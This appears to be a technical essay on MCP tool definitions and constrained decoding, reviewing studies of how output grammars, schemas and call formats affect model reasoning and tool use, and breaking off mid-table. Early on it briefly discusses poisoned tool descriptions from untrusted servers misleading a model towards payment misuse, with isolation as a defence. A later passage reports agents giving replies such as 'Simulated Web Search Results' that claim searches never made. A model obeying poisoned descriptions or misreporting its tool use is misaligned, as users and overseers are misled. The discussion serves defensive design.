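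The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a rule against trusting annotations from untrusted servers, so it already bases trust on the source. The specification's tools page has no equivalent requirement for descriptions, although the key principles in the November 2025 version refer more broadly to "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations".

Extending the rule to all descriptions would be sensible, but the rule is harder to follow for descriptions than for annotations. A host can ignore an annotation and assume the worst, but if it ignores a description, the model may not know how to use the tool. The host therefore has to let the model read the description and limit what the model can do afterwards.

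The host could keep servers apart by running the weather tool with a model that has no access to payments, and reserving the bank's tools for another model that never sees the weather server's text. The weather developer could still mislead the first model, but that model would have no payment tool to misuse. MCPTox did not test this arrangement, since it put poisoned and genuine tools in the same context.

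Separation causes problems when a task needs both servers. Suppose the user wants to pay the deposit on a boat only if Saturday will be dry. The model that makes the payment needs the forecast but must not receive the weather developer's prose. A typed barrier that lets through only "dry" or "wet" would keep the prose out, though the developer could still lie about the weather.

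## What strict output grammars cost in reasoning

A host can force a model to answer a weather question with "dry" or "wet" by blocking every other token. The answer will always be valid, but the model may be wrong more often than if it could first write a few sentences about the forecast. The same problem could affect tool calls. When a user asks an agent to pay Anna a third of a 31.50 euro lunch bill, a model restricted to the `send_payment` grammar can write 10.50 but can't write out the division first.

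Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether constrained decoding makes models reason worse. This is partly because developers often ask for a format, block the tokens that would break it, and leave the model no room to work out its answer, all at the same time.

### How masking shifts probabilities

In constrained decoding, blocking the forbidden tokens is called masking, and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to one is called renormalisation. Let *Z* be the total probability of the allowed tokens at a step. If the model on its own would write a valid text *y* with probability *p*(*y*), then masking gives that text the probability

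```
q(y) = p(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)
```

because the software divides by *Z* at each of the *n* steps. The values of *Z* depend on the tokens already written, so masking can raise one valid text far more than another.

Suppose that only "ab" and "cd" are valid. The model starts with "a" 90% of the time and with "c" 10% of the time. After "a", it writes "b" only 1% of the time, while after "c" it always writes "d".

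| Output | Model alone | With masking | Valid texts only, in the model's own proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.9% | 90% | 8.3% |
| cd | 10% | 10% | 91.7% |
| Anything invalid | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |

Without masking, the model writes "cd" about eleven times as often as "ab", but with masking it writes "ab" more often. The mask allows both "a" and "c" at the first step, since either can begin a valid text, and the model usually picks "a". The mask then allows only "b", however low the probability the model gives it.

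The last column shows the probability of each text given that the whole text is valid, which is *p*(*y*) divided by the total probability of all valid texts. For "ab", this is 0.009 / 0.109. A host could produce these proportions by letting the model write freely and discarding invalid texts, but in this example it would need about nine attempts on average to get a valid one.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with five binary digits, where a text that starts with 0 can continue only with zeros. If the model assigns every text the same probability, 00000 should make up one in 17 valid outputs, but masking produces it half the time. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with words. The model would write "great" or "huge", but the grammar forbids both, so it writes "real" and ends up with "real disaster", although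 "major success" was also valid.

To avoid such traps, the software would need the probability that each allowed token leads to a valid ending. In the example, that probability is 0.01 after a and 1 after c. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), Park and colleagues showed in 2024 that masking distorts a model's distribution, and introduced a correction that learns from earlier dead ends. The correction can need thousands of samples to start working. When Özgü and colleagues tried it on a full grammar for database queries, one sample took about 84 minutes.

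Their own method trains a small predictor on 1,000 free outputs for each grammar. On 14 grammars, it brought the output four to five times closer to the ideal proportions than masking did, and it took at most 25% longer. They tested one model and measured the distance between distributions, so the result doesn't show that the answers were more often right. The method would suit a bank tool that a host calls thousands of times, but a host that often receives new schemas would have to train a new predictor for each.

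### The dispute of 2024

The distortion is a mathematical fact, but it doesn't prove that models give worse answers in practice. The first prominent evidence that they do came from *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of four names. Accuracy fell when the models had to answer in a set format, and stricter formats generally reduced it more.

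Some of the losses had simple causes. With the provider's JSON mode switched on, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every Last Letter response. Models generate text from left to right, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer. Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% on GSM8K when prompted for JSON of any kind and 23% when prompted for particular fields, with no masking in either case. But about 60% of its JSON answers to GSM8K failed to parse, which may explain much of that drop.

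Formats also helped on some tasks. Gemini 1.5 Flash was much better in JSON mode at choosing among 49 medical diagnoses, and Tam and colleagues suspect that the smaller set of possible answers prevented mistakes.

The company .txt, which makes Outlines, a popular program for constrained decoding, replied on 20 November 2024. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt argued that the comparison was unfair because the free and structured runs used different prompts. One JSON-mode prompt told the model "You must use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON.

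Kurt also scored one set of recorded free-text responses to Last Letter in three ways, changing only how the final answer was found. Accuracy was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with the second model that Tam and colleagues had used for this step, and 61% with a few looser patterns. More liberal parsing therefore raised the measured accuracy by 26 points without any change in the reasoning.

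Kurt then reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Structured output scored slightly higher on each, with 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter and 44% against 41% on a task about shuffled objects. The company has an obvious interest in this result. Kurt's grammar for Last Letter also allowed only answers of four capital letters, so part of the gain there may come from ruling out impossible answers. Both sides used models that are long out of date, but the objection about prompts shaped the later experiments.

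### Asking for a format and enforcing it

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) kept the prompt the same and switched only the masking on or off to separate the two costs. They tested ten models on competition maths, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

Six of the models were open-weight (anyone can download and run them) and had 3 to 32 billion parameters. For these models, asking for a format lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format reduced it by another 1.6 points. Lee and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those 39 it was present before any masking.

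Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92% but did not improve accuracy, partly because the liberal scoring method included searching malformed text for an answer. A strict server would have rejected almost half of the unenforced outputs, so enforcement would have been a large gain for that server.

The result for JSON, the format that MCP uses, was also worse than the average of 1.6 points. On the maths problems, the six models lost an average of 6.6 points when the prompt asked for JSON and 11.0 when the software also enforced it. The smallest model, SmolLM3-3B, lost 11.9 points in the first case and 22.8 in the second.

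Asking for a structured answer seems to lower accuracy by changing how much the models write. The structured answer was shorter than the free one in 71% of cases, and the median difference in length over all cases was 162 tokens. Right answers most often became wrong where the length changed most.

Most of the newer closed models did not have this problem. Without enforcement, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano were on average slightly more accurate with a format than without one, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether special training or general progress explains the difference. Four models from three companies are also a small sample.

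GPT-5.4 nano did badly when the software enforced a format other than JSON. On maths it lost 59 points with XML and 29 with LaTeX, but gained 2 with JSON. It wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer belonged. With the same prompt and enforced XML, GPT-5 nano scored 87% and GPT-5.4 nano scored 30%, so the grammar alone can't explain the drop. Lee and colleagues think the newer model's training in structured output concentrated on JSON. If so, a tool protocol has a practical reason to stay with JSON, and a new agent language such as O'Connor's CBCL might work poorly with existing models, even if it is easy to parse.

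A later test reached the opposite conclusion about whether asking for JSON or enforcing it lowers accuracy more. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), asking for JSON changed the accuracy of three models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, about 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The size of each effect evidently depends on the model, and a developer can measure it only by running the same tasks with and without enforcement.

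### A proof that masking does no harm

In *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues use the masking formula to defend the practice. They assume that the prompt and the model's reasoning are fixed, that the grammar allows the right answer, and that only the answer is constrained. Masking then divides the right answer's probability by a product of numbers that are each at most 1, so the probability never falls. It rises if the mask removes any token the model might have written on the way to that answer.

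The example with "ab" and "cd" is consistent with this. If "ab" is the right answer, its probability rises from 0.9% to 90%. If "cd" is right, *Z* is 1 at both steps and the probability of "cd" stays at 10%.

The second case also shows that the proof ignores the difference between an invalid output and a valid wrong one. The right answer is no less likely than before, but the probability of the valid wrong answer rises from 0.9% to 90%. Nguyen and colleagues measure accuracy, which counts both kinds of error as equally bad. For the bank, a valid wrong call is worse because it moves the money, whereas the server rejects an invalid call and the model can try again. If the model writes freely and starts afresh after each rejection, it ends with "cd" about 92% of the time.

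The assumptions also exclude some common situations. A developer who turns on enforcement usually also changes the prompt to request the format, and that request itself can hurt reasoning. If the grammar also covers the reasoning, the mask can steer the model towards a better or worse line of thought, and Nguyen and colleagues agree that the effect is then unpredictable. In their tests, forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a set of competition problems by 6.6 points.

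The grammar can also exclude the right answer. Many models wrap their JSON in a Markdown code fence, a line of three backticks before and after it. If the grammar forbids the fence, the mask blocks these answers even when the host would have accepted them.

The list of saved recipients is the more serious case for the bank. Suppose the host enforces that list during generation, and the user asks to pay a new landlord. The mask blocks the landlord's account number, so once the model starts writing the recipient, it can only complete somebody else's account number. A validator that checks the finished call would instead reject the landlord's number, and no money would go to the wrong person. The rule is therefore safer as a check on finished calls, unless the model can tell in advance that it should not make the call.

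Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, start from the same formula and identify a harm. Dividing by a small *Z* gives the biggest boost to texts containing tokens to which the model assigned low probability, and forcing those tokens puts the model in a context it would rarely have produced. In their example, the model must solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 in a format that holds only the final answer. It writes 27, which is the value of 2*x* − 1, an intermediate step. When it can write a draft first, it gives the correct answer, 14.

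The two papers' findings are compatible because Nguyen and colleagues compare answers that follow the same reasoning, while in the equation the format removed the reasoning.

### Gains from ruling out impossible answers

Nguyen and colleagues also measured what happens when a grammar uses knowledge about the task. For Last Letter they first enforced only the JSON format, then also required an answer of exactly four letters. In these runs the models reasoned freely and the constraint applied only to the final answer:

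| Model | No enforcement | Format only | Format and four letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

Most of the gains come from correcting slips between the reasoning and the answer. In one case the model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya". When the output had to be four letters, it wrote "oyaa". On GSM8K, a rule that answers must be whole numbers turned "28.00" into 28, which the scorer could match.

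These results support precise schemas. The three currency codes in `send_payment` should help the model in the same way, because they rule out "euros" but still allow the correct code. A schema can't help as much with the amount, because the bank can't know how many digits the correct amount has.

Some of the paper's larger improvements reflect how outputs were scored more than how well the model reasoned. Gemma2-9B, prompted to put both its reasoning and its answer into JSON, scored 0% on GSM8K without enforcement and 87% with format and answer constraints. Only 0.2% of its unenforced outputs parsed, because the scoring treated even a code fence as a failure. A host that removed the fence before parsing might have recovered many of those answers without constraining the model.

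### Valid output that hides wrong answers

Models small enough to run on a phone have less capacity to spare for formatting. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with under 2 billion parameters on simple arithmetic, logic and similar tasks, producing 15,000 outputs in total. One condition used a prompt requesting JSON, and another enforced a schema with a single answer field.

| | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
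|---|---|---|
| Valid output | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, even if malformed | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in valid output | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer in valid output | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The effect of enforcing the schema depends on the receiver. A liberal receiver that could find the answer in malformed JSON would lose 8.7 points. A strict one would lose only 1 point, because it couldn't use the malformed answers anyway, but it would also lose a way to detect failures. Without enforcement, more than a third of the outputs were visibly broken, and a host could ask for those again. With enforcement, every output looked fine, but about eight in nine were wrong. Allman and others objected to tolerant receivers because they let faults go unnoticed, and a strict grammar has the same effect here.

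Ray's second experiment is closer to a real tool call. Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 requests into calendar entries, each with a date, time, duration, attendee and topic. All its entries were valid with or without enforcement, but the share with correct details fell from 91.5% without enforcement to 48.0% with it. In one case the user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, and the model entered 180 minutes, which a calendar would have accepted.

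Masking alone can't explain this drop. If the unenforced entries were all valid and the prompts were the same, the proof by Nguyen and colleagues implies that masking with the same schema could not have made the correct entries less likely. Something else must have differed, such as the prompt, the software that ran the model, or a grammar narrower than the published schema. In the prompt template that Ray prints, field names like `duration_minutes` are only placeholders, which are replaced with values before the model reads the prompt. The model still got the names right without enforcement, so it probably received more information than that template provides. All 104 failures under enforcement included a wrong duration, and 102 had no other error. This pattern looks more like a fault in the handling of one field than a general loss of reasoning.

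Ray's broader advice still holds despite this doubt. Having nearly 100% valid calls doesn't show that the calls are correct, so developers should also count the valid calls that are wrong.

Model size alone doesn't determine whether a strict grammar reduces accuracy. SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate under the enforced schema because its unenforced JSON was so poor, while the larger Qwen2.5-3B lost 15.3 points. In code generation, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that constraints helped a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter one when they fit the target well.

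### Reasoning before formatting

Almost every team in this dispute found that models do better when they work out the answer before formatting it. One theoretical reason is that each token of reasoning gives the model another step of computation. Lee and colleagues cite a proof by Banerjee and others that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no room to reason, can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve.

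One way to separate the two tasks is to have the model answer in free text, then use a second call to put the answer into the required format. In tests by Lee and colleagues, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of open-weight model, task and format, by 6.8 points on average, and significantly lowered it in 2. Turning on thinking mode, in which the model reasons in a hidden scratchpad before it answers, improved 43 combinations, by 9.2 points on average, but made 11 worse. It also did not reverse the drop in writing quality caused by LaTeX.

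Reddy and colleagues apply the mask only in the second call, with the free draft in the model's context. The draft makes the required format more probable, so the mask has less to change. Across six models and four problem sets, this raised the share of answers that were valid and correct from 32.9% to 43.5%. A 1-billion-parameter model went from 15.2% to 39.0% on GSM8K.

A second call adds delay and roughly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues avoided this in an earlier paper, *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), by letting the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token, which switches the mask on within the same call. Their October paper puts the extra length at fewer than 15 tokens.

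That paper also shows how much the order can matter for a weak model. On Last Letter, Llama3-8B got 2% right when it had to reason inside a JSON field and 71% when it reasoned first, with the same rule about four letters. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 93% and 96%. Kurt got 77% from a Llama 3 model of the same size with the reasoning inside JSON, but that prompt included a worked example in exactly the required format, and the prompt behind the 2% result did not.

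Training can also help a model fit its grammar. Tuccio and colleagues rewarded Llama models for valid outputs that had high probability under the original model and from which that model could reconstruct the input. This gained 9.8 points on average over plain masking and didn't slow the finished model. The method requires access to the model's parameters, which the bank and most hosts don't have.

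Recent commercial models may not need any of this if the schema leaves room for reasoning. *Prove What You Can* (2026) tested five of them on logic problems, using a schema in which every goal, step and verdict begins with a free-text reasoning field. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, accuracy ranged from 0.1 points lower to 1.4 points higher. The step-by-step method also had a fixed format, with two fields, so the comparison shows only that a more elaborate schema did not meaningfully reduce accuracy.

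The bank could add a reasoning field to `send_payment` in the same way, but it would then receive the model's notes on the user's affairs with every payment. Field order also has no meaning in JSON, so a host might let the model write the amount before the reasoning, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. It is simpler for the host to let the model divide the lunch bill in free text and to enforce the grammar only once the call begins. The server then receives only the finished arguments, and MCP doesn't have to change.

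## What strict call formats cost in tool use

A grammar for tool calls limits what an agent can do as well as how it writes. Suppose a host makes the model start every turn with the name of a tool, and the only permitted names are `send_payment` and `list_payments`. The user asks whether a landlord may raise the rent in the middle of a lease. Neither tool can help, so the agent should answer without calling one. But the grammar allows only tokens that lead to one of the two names, so the agent has to list payments or send one.

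The host can add "None" to the list, but the model may choose it less often under a grammar than when it writes freely. *The Format Tax* found that enforcing a format usually does little harm, but it doesn't answer this question. It warns against applying its averages to function calling, where correctness depends partly on meeting a constraint.

### Choosing no tool

Janghoon Lee (not the Lee of *The Format Tax*) studied this question in *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), using three small Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The test used 200 pairs of items from MetaTool, a public benchmark. Both items in a pair contain the same request and a list of ten tools, but only one of the lists includes a tool that fits. For the other item, the right answer is "None", which the prompt offers as an option.

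Lee ran every item in English and again with the request in Korean, under three conditions with the same prompt:

- Free: the model could write up to 256 tokens.
- Stopped: the software cut the answer off at the end of the first line.
- Restricted: the answer also had to be one of the ten tool names or "None".

Five runs of each combination made 36,000 requests in total. A grammar determines both which tokens the model may write and when it has to finish. The stopped condition is included to separate these two effects, which a comparison of only free and restricted output would combine.

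| Model and language | Chose the right tool: free / stopped / restricted | Correctly chose "None": free / stopped / restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 26.0% / 16.5% / 43.0% | 65.0% / 59.0% / 35.5% |
| 0.6B, Korean | 18.5% / 6.0% / 38.5% | 64.0% / 44.0% / 63.5% |
| 1.7B, English | 33.8% / 34.0% / 45.0% | 77.0% / 74.5% / 50.5% |
| 1.7B, Korean | 30.9% / 30.5% / 41.0% | 73.0% / 61.5% / 48.5% |
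| 4B, English | 12.9% / 66.6% / 72.5% | 57.0% / 57.0% / 48.2% |
| 4B, Korean | 6.0% / 55.2% / 68.7% | 58.2% / 57.7% / 59.7% |

Restricting output improved tool choice in all six rows compared with free output. In five of them, however, models correctly declined to call a tool less often, by 29.5 points in the worst case, and four of these drops were too large to put down to chance. Most of the 4B model's gains of about 60 points in choosing tools came from stopping at the first line. Lee counts any answer that names two or more tools as wrong, so the model's longer answers probably failed because they went on to mention other tools.

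For the smallest model in Korean, two large effects nearly cancel. Stopping at the first line lowered how often the model correctly declined by 20.0 points, largely because it often had not written a readable answer by then. Adding the list raised the rate by 19.5 points, since every output was now one of eleven valid answers. The total change was −0.5 points, so without the stopped condition, the restriction would have appeared to make no difference.

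Lee also found that, counting each run separately, the list had repaired 698 outputs that should have declined, which were wrong when stopped and right when restricted. Of these, 545 had contained no readable answer, and none was a correct decision that the scoring rule had rejected. Lee concludes that the grammar makes output readable without improving the model's judgment. A simpler explanation also fits some of the data. In an exploratory comparison of 16 models, the list helped more where a model had made more mistakes, and whether those mistakes were unreadable or just wrong didn't seem to matter.

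If half of all requests need no tool, restriction raises overall accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, but the effect depends on that share. For the smallest model in English, restriction helps overall only if fewer than about 37% of requests need no tool. The two kinds of error also have different consequences. A banking agent that wrongly declines to make a call annoys the user, while one that wrongly makes a call may send money.

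These figures may not apply to ordinary hosts. Lee gave the models plain text to continue, whereas most hosts use a chat format. In that format, the models tended to start with something other than a tool name, and the list would typically have blocked 85% to 100% of the first token's probability. Masking can distort the choice more when it removes that much. However, the chat format produced far fewer unreadable answers, and the two larger models declined more accurately in it. The test also had no arguments and used only one grammar engine.

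In an earlier study, *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025), enforcing a list of tool names plus "None" had mixed effects on how often models correctly declined to call a tool. The rate fell from 83.6% to 60.9% for Qwen2.5-3B and stayed at 78% for Qwen2.5-7B, but rose from 43.6% to 72.3% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 53.5% to 66.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. The list hurt the model that had declined most reliably and helped the two that had been least reliable. It clearly helped with choosing tools, raising Qwen2.5-7B from 49.5% to 78.1% on a second benchmark.

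Lee, Song and colleagues propose renaming the tools. Small models often call a plausible-sounding tool that doesn't exist, apparently because the listed names aren't the ones they tend to produce. The researchers showed the model each tool's description, asked it 32 times for a name, and kept the one with the most near-duplicates. The host translates this name back into the real one before sending the call. With Llama 3.1 8B, renaming cut invented names by 80% and raised correct declining to 66.0%, about as much as the enforced list did. With Qwen2.5-3B, it raised correct declining slightly, to 86.2%, whereas the list had lowered it. The results for choosing tools depended on the model. On the second benchmark's single-turn tasks, renaming helped the two Qwen models much less than the list did, but it matched the list for Llama 3.2 3B and beat it for Llama 3.1 8B, by 68.6% to 64.8%.

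If the host enforces the grammar only once a call begins, as it could for the lunch bill, the model is unmasked when it decides whether to call a tool, but it still can't invent a tool name. Neither study tested this arrangement, so its effect on declining to call a tool is unknown.

### A reply format that blocks tools

A grammar can also stop an agent from calling tools at all. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, noticed this in a working system that analyses enquiries from foreign buyers. The agent was supposed to search the web for the buyer's company and return its analysis as JSON. When the developers turned on a schema for the reply, the agent stopped searching but still produced valid analyses.

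To reproduce the problem, Li and colleagues gave six open-weight models, with 20 to 397 billion parameters, an enquiry about LED strip lights. Every model called a tool in all five runs without a reply schema, but none did in any run with the schema. Shortening the schema to a few fields made no difference, and neither did an API setting that is supposed to force a tool call.

This happened because the software that runs the model turned the schema into a grammar and applied it to everything the model wrote, starting with the first token. A reply that fits the schema has to begin with a curly brace. Qwen models begin a tool call with a tag that opens with an angle bracket, so the grammar blocked the tag, however high a probability the model gave it. JSON allows an angle bracket inside a text value, but by then the model is already writing its reply instead of a tool call. Li and colleagues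 slightly overstate this when they write that valid JSON never has a place for the character.

Training can't solve this, because the mask acts after the model has computed its probabilities. Four fine-tuned versions of one model, including one trained on 6,000 examples, still made no calls.

Some replies had empty lists where the findings should have been. One gave the buyer's background as "Simulated Web Search Results", and another set `need_search` to true although no search followed. All of these replies could pass a schema check, so a developer who monitored only whether the output was valid would have missed the failure.

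The solution was two passes. In the first, the model calls tools without a reply schema. In the second, it has no tools and writes its reply under the schema, with the tool results in its context. In the production system, this restored tool calls to 100% and kept every reply valid, but it required an extra model call and more tokens. Li and colleagues also suggest that a grammar could permit either a tool call or a JSON reply, which would avoid the second pass.

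GPT-5.4-mini, the only closed model in the test, called tools with and without the schema. Its provider may apply the grammar only to the final reply, but outsiders can't check this. Five runs of one task would normally be weak evidence, but the mechanism explains why the result never varied, and more than 200 further requests to one of the Qwen models also produced no calls. The same cause is likely for the other model families but unproven, because Li and colleagues traced the mask only for Qwen's call format in one serving program.

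MCP doesn't govern how a host generates text, so a server would simply receive no calls.

### Calls written as yes or no

Some developers want to drop JSON from tool calls altogether. Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, had the model write a short assessment, followed by the name of every available tool and the word YES or NO. A customer who wants to talk to someone about an old order might lead to this output:

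```
Thinking: The customer asks for a person and mentions a past order.
Website Information – NO
Talk to a Human – YES
Past Purchases – YES
Assessment finished.
```

A simple parser finds the YES lines and runs those tools, and another model can then write the reply. The model selecting tools has to consider every one on the list, and can decline them all by answering NO to each. The format is stricter than the word "natural" suggests. After the free-text assessment, three tools allow only eight valid combinations of YES and NO, so a recognizer for them is trivial.

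Johnson and colleagues compared this format with ordinary structured calls on ten models, using invented messages to a music venue's customer service and to a mental health assistant. An answer counted as right only if the model chose exactly the expected tools. Over 6,400 trials, accuracy rose from 69.1% with structured calls to 87.5% with this format, and every model improved.

The comparison changed more than the format. The yes-or-no prompt included an instruction to think first and a separate step for choosing tools, and reasoning before formatting helps by itself. The structured version included the tool descriptions twice, once in the prompt and once in the schemas, which is probably part of why it used 1,319 tokens per trial against 905. Only 6 of the 32 messages needed no tool, so the averages are weak evidence of how well the model declines to call one.

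In *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, Somma, Plante and Premji (2026) repeated the experiment with their own software, 14 models and 8,560 trials. The yes-or-no format scored 62.3% and structured calls scored 47.4%. The yes-or-no format produced 51 errors and structured calls produced 755, counting both failed requests and outputs the software could not parse.

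Two models account for most of this gap in reliability. Mistral 7B, which has no built-in support for structured calls, failed in all 320 of its structured trials, and a Qwen3 model failed in 307 of 320. Together they produced 83% of the structured errors. Somma and colleagues also gave a zero to any condition in which at least 70 of 80 trials failed. This rule is reasonable, because one such condition would otherwise have scored 100% on the four trials that worked. Without the rule, structured calls average 51.9% and the gain shrinks to 10.4 points.

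The two studies roughly agree on the average gain but not on individual models, even though they used the same messages and tool descriptions:

| Model | Gain in the original study | Gain in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | more than 50 points | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.3 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.2 | −33.7 (partial data) |
| GPT-5 | 6.2 | 1.6 |

Somma and colleagues suggest that heavy training on structured calls leaves models less to gain from plain language. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fit that explanation, but Claude Sonnet 4, also a leading model, had the largest gain in the replication, at 43.1 points, because it scored only 18.8% with structured calls. A score that low may be due to a problem in the test software. Differences in how each study sent requests and read the answers could also explain why Kimi K2's advantage vanished. All the models date from 2025 or earlier,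 and newer ones have probably had even more training on structured calls.

Neither study tested tools with arguments. A YES from the model is enough to fetch a customer's past purchases, but `send_payment` needs an amount, a currency and an account number. The host could request these in a second step, but that step would again need either a schema or prose. If the model wrote "about ten euros to Anna", the parser would have to infer the exact amount and the account number.

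### Calls written as code

A model can also write its calls as a short program. To pay two friends a third each of a 31.50 euro lunch bill, it might write:

```python
share = round(31.50 / 3, 2)
for account in [anna, ben]:
    send_payment(amount=share, currency="EUR", recipient=account)
```

The program does the division, which a bare JSON call cannot do, and makes both payments without another model turn. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared Python calls with JSON calls on 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark. They tested 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models released between November 2024 and July 2026.

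Python matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models. Two versions of GPT-5.6 gained the most, at 10.6 points each. But the average over all the models was slightly lower with Python, at 77.0% against 78.6% for JSON, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini lost about 20 to 27 points. These three often wrote the two characters `\n` where the program needed a real line break, so any script of more than one line crashed. Across the other 11 models, Python averaged 82.3% and JSON 78.0%.

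Python did worst on tasks that needed several independent calls. Accuracy fell by an average of 14.1 points in the two main categories of these tasks. The line-break fault explains part of the loss, since several calls usually take several lines. Leaving out the three affected models narrowed the gap.

A separate test with 7 to 48 calls per task gave nearly the opposite result. Python matched or beat JSON for 13 of the 14 models, and GPT-5's score rose from 71.9% with JSON to 96.9% with Python. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote complete sets of up to 70 JSON calls but failed every task that needed 100, while its Python scripts made all 100 calls. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 calls in JSON too, so the limit is specific to particular models or their software. The main part of the test had only 32 tasks, so the results for individual models are rough. Still, a loop is a natural way to repeat a call, and it doesn't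 get longer as the number of repetitions grows.

The benchmark's functions only returned the arguments they received. When one step depended on another, as in finding a circle's circumference and using it as the side of a square, the script calculated the intermediate value itself. A script can't do that for a value it has to get from a server, such as a bank balance. The results therefore show how well models write arguments, but not how well their scripts handle real server replies.

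Code is also far harder to check than a fixed call. With JSON, the host can see the amount and recipient before it runs the call. In the lunch example, the amount isn't known until the program runs, and a longer script might choose its recipients from the results of earlier calls. Because Python is Turing-complete, no checker can work out in advance what every possible script will do. Patel and colleagues had the model submit its whole script as one text field to a tool that runs commands. A schema for that tool can require the field to be text but can't restrict the payments the script makes.

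The host can recover some of this control by running the script in isolation, with access only to the tool functions. Each function then has to validate its arguments when the script calls it, because Python doesn't enforce type annotations. The bank's server would still receive ordinary calls and could reject a bad one. But the first payment may already have gone through when the second fails, and a user who has to approve the script beforehand needs to be able to read Python.

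### Stricter fields and longer definitions

Most MCP developers face a smaller decision, which is how tightly to define each field. In *Do stricter MCP tool schemas increase agent reliability?* (Fox, 2026), Pamela Fox describes a test with a tool that records expenses. Fox expected stricter schemas to win clearly. The agent received 17 messages, such as "Yesterday I bought a sandwich for $12.50", and had to fill in the date, amount and category. Fox varied the definition of the category field and ran the messages on GPT-4.1 mini:

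| Definition of the category field | Tool called | Right category | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 15 of 17 | 14 | 374 |
| Enumerated values only (two versions) | 16 of 17 in both | 13 in both | 412 and 424 |
| Enumerated values and description | 17 of 17 | 15 | 836 |

The combination did best, but it put only one more expense in the right category than the description alone. That difference may be chance, since the two versions with enumerated values produce the same JSON Schema and still scored 15 and 14 on GPT-4o. On GPT-4o and GPT-5.3-Codex, the description alone did as well as the combination, while enumerated values alone did worse. The guidance on how to choose a category apparently helped more than the list of permitted values. Some of the errors are also debatable. For example, Fox expected a spa treatment under "Health & Fitness", but the newer models chose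 "Apparel and Beauty".

When given only a description, GPT-4.1 mini sometimes asked the user for a category instead of calling the tool. Fox counted this as a failure because the description included an instruction to pick the closest category. For a payment, asking may be better, for instance if the user has two contacts called Anna. A bank that lists its permitted recipients should therefore also tell the model when to ask.

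Stricter schemas made no difference for dates. Fox tried plain text, text with a description of the format, a date type, and a pattern that allowed only digits and hyphens in the right places. GPT-4.1 mini got 12 of 17 dates right with each of them, GPT-4o got 15, and GPT-5.3-Codex got all 17. The field's name, `expense_date`, was apparently enough for the models to use the standard format. GPT-4.1 mini's failures were mistakes in counting days, such as entering last Monday for "two Mondays ago", which no date pattern can catch. A strict type still protects the server from a model that writes dates differently, and it added fewer than 100 tokens.

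The combined category definition used about twice as many tokens as the others. Fox labels the token count as schema size, but with GPT-5.3-Codex it rose from 862 to 1,114 when the model reasoned for longer, so it must include more than the schema. It is therefore only a rough guide to the size of a definition. A host normally sends every tool definition with each request, so fifty tools at 836 tokens each would add about 42,000 tokens to it, compared with about 20,000 for the shorter versions.

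The extra length adds expense and delay, but it may not reduce accuracy by much. In a test of 31 tasks, Patel and colleagues increased the number of tool definitions in the context to 128, and accuracy with JSON calls fell by 2.3 points on average. However, the added tools came from unrelated fields, and a model can ignore those more easily than fifty banking tools with similar names.

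## Rejecting, repairing or explaining a faulty call

However precisely a bank defines its fields, some faulty calls will still arrive. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the rent, and the model calls `send_payment` with the amount `"1.200"`. The schema requires a number, and this is text. As with `"1.050"`, the reader's country decides whether it means twelve hundred or one point two. The server can respond in four ways:

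| Response | What the server does | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Reject without explanation | Pays nothing | "Transfer rejected" |
| Reject with explanation | Pays nothing | The field, the rule, the value received and both possible readings |
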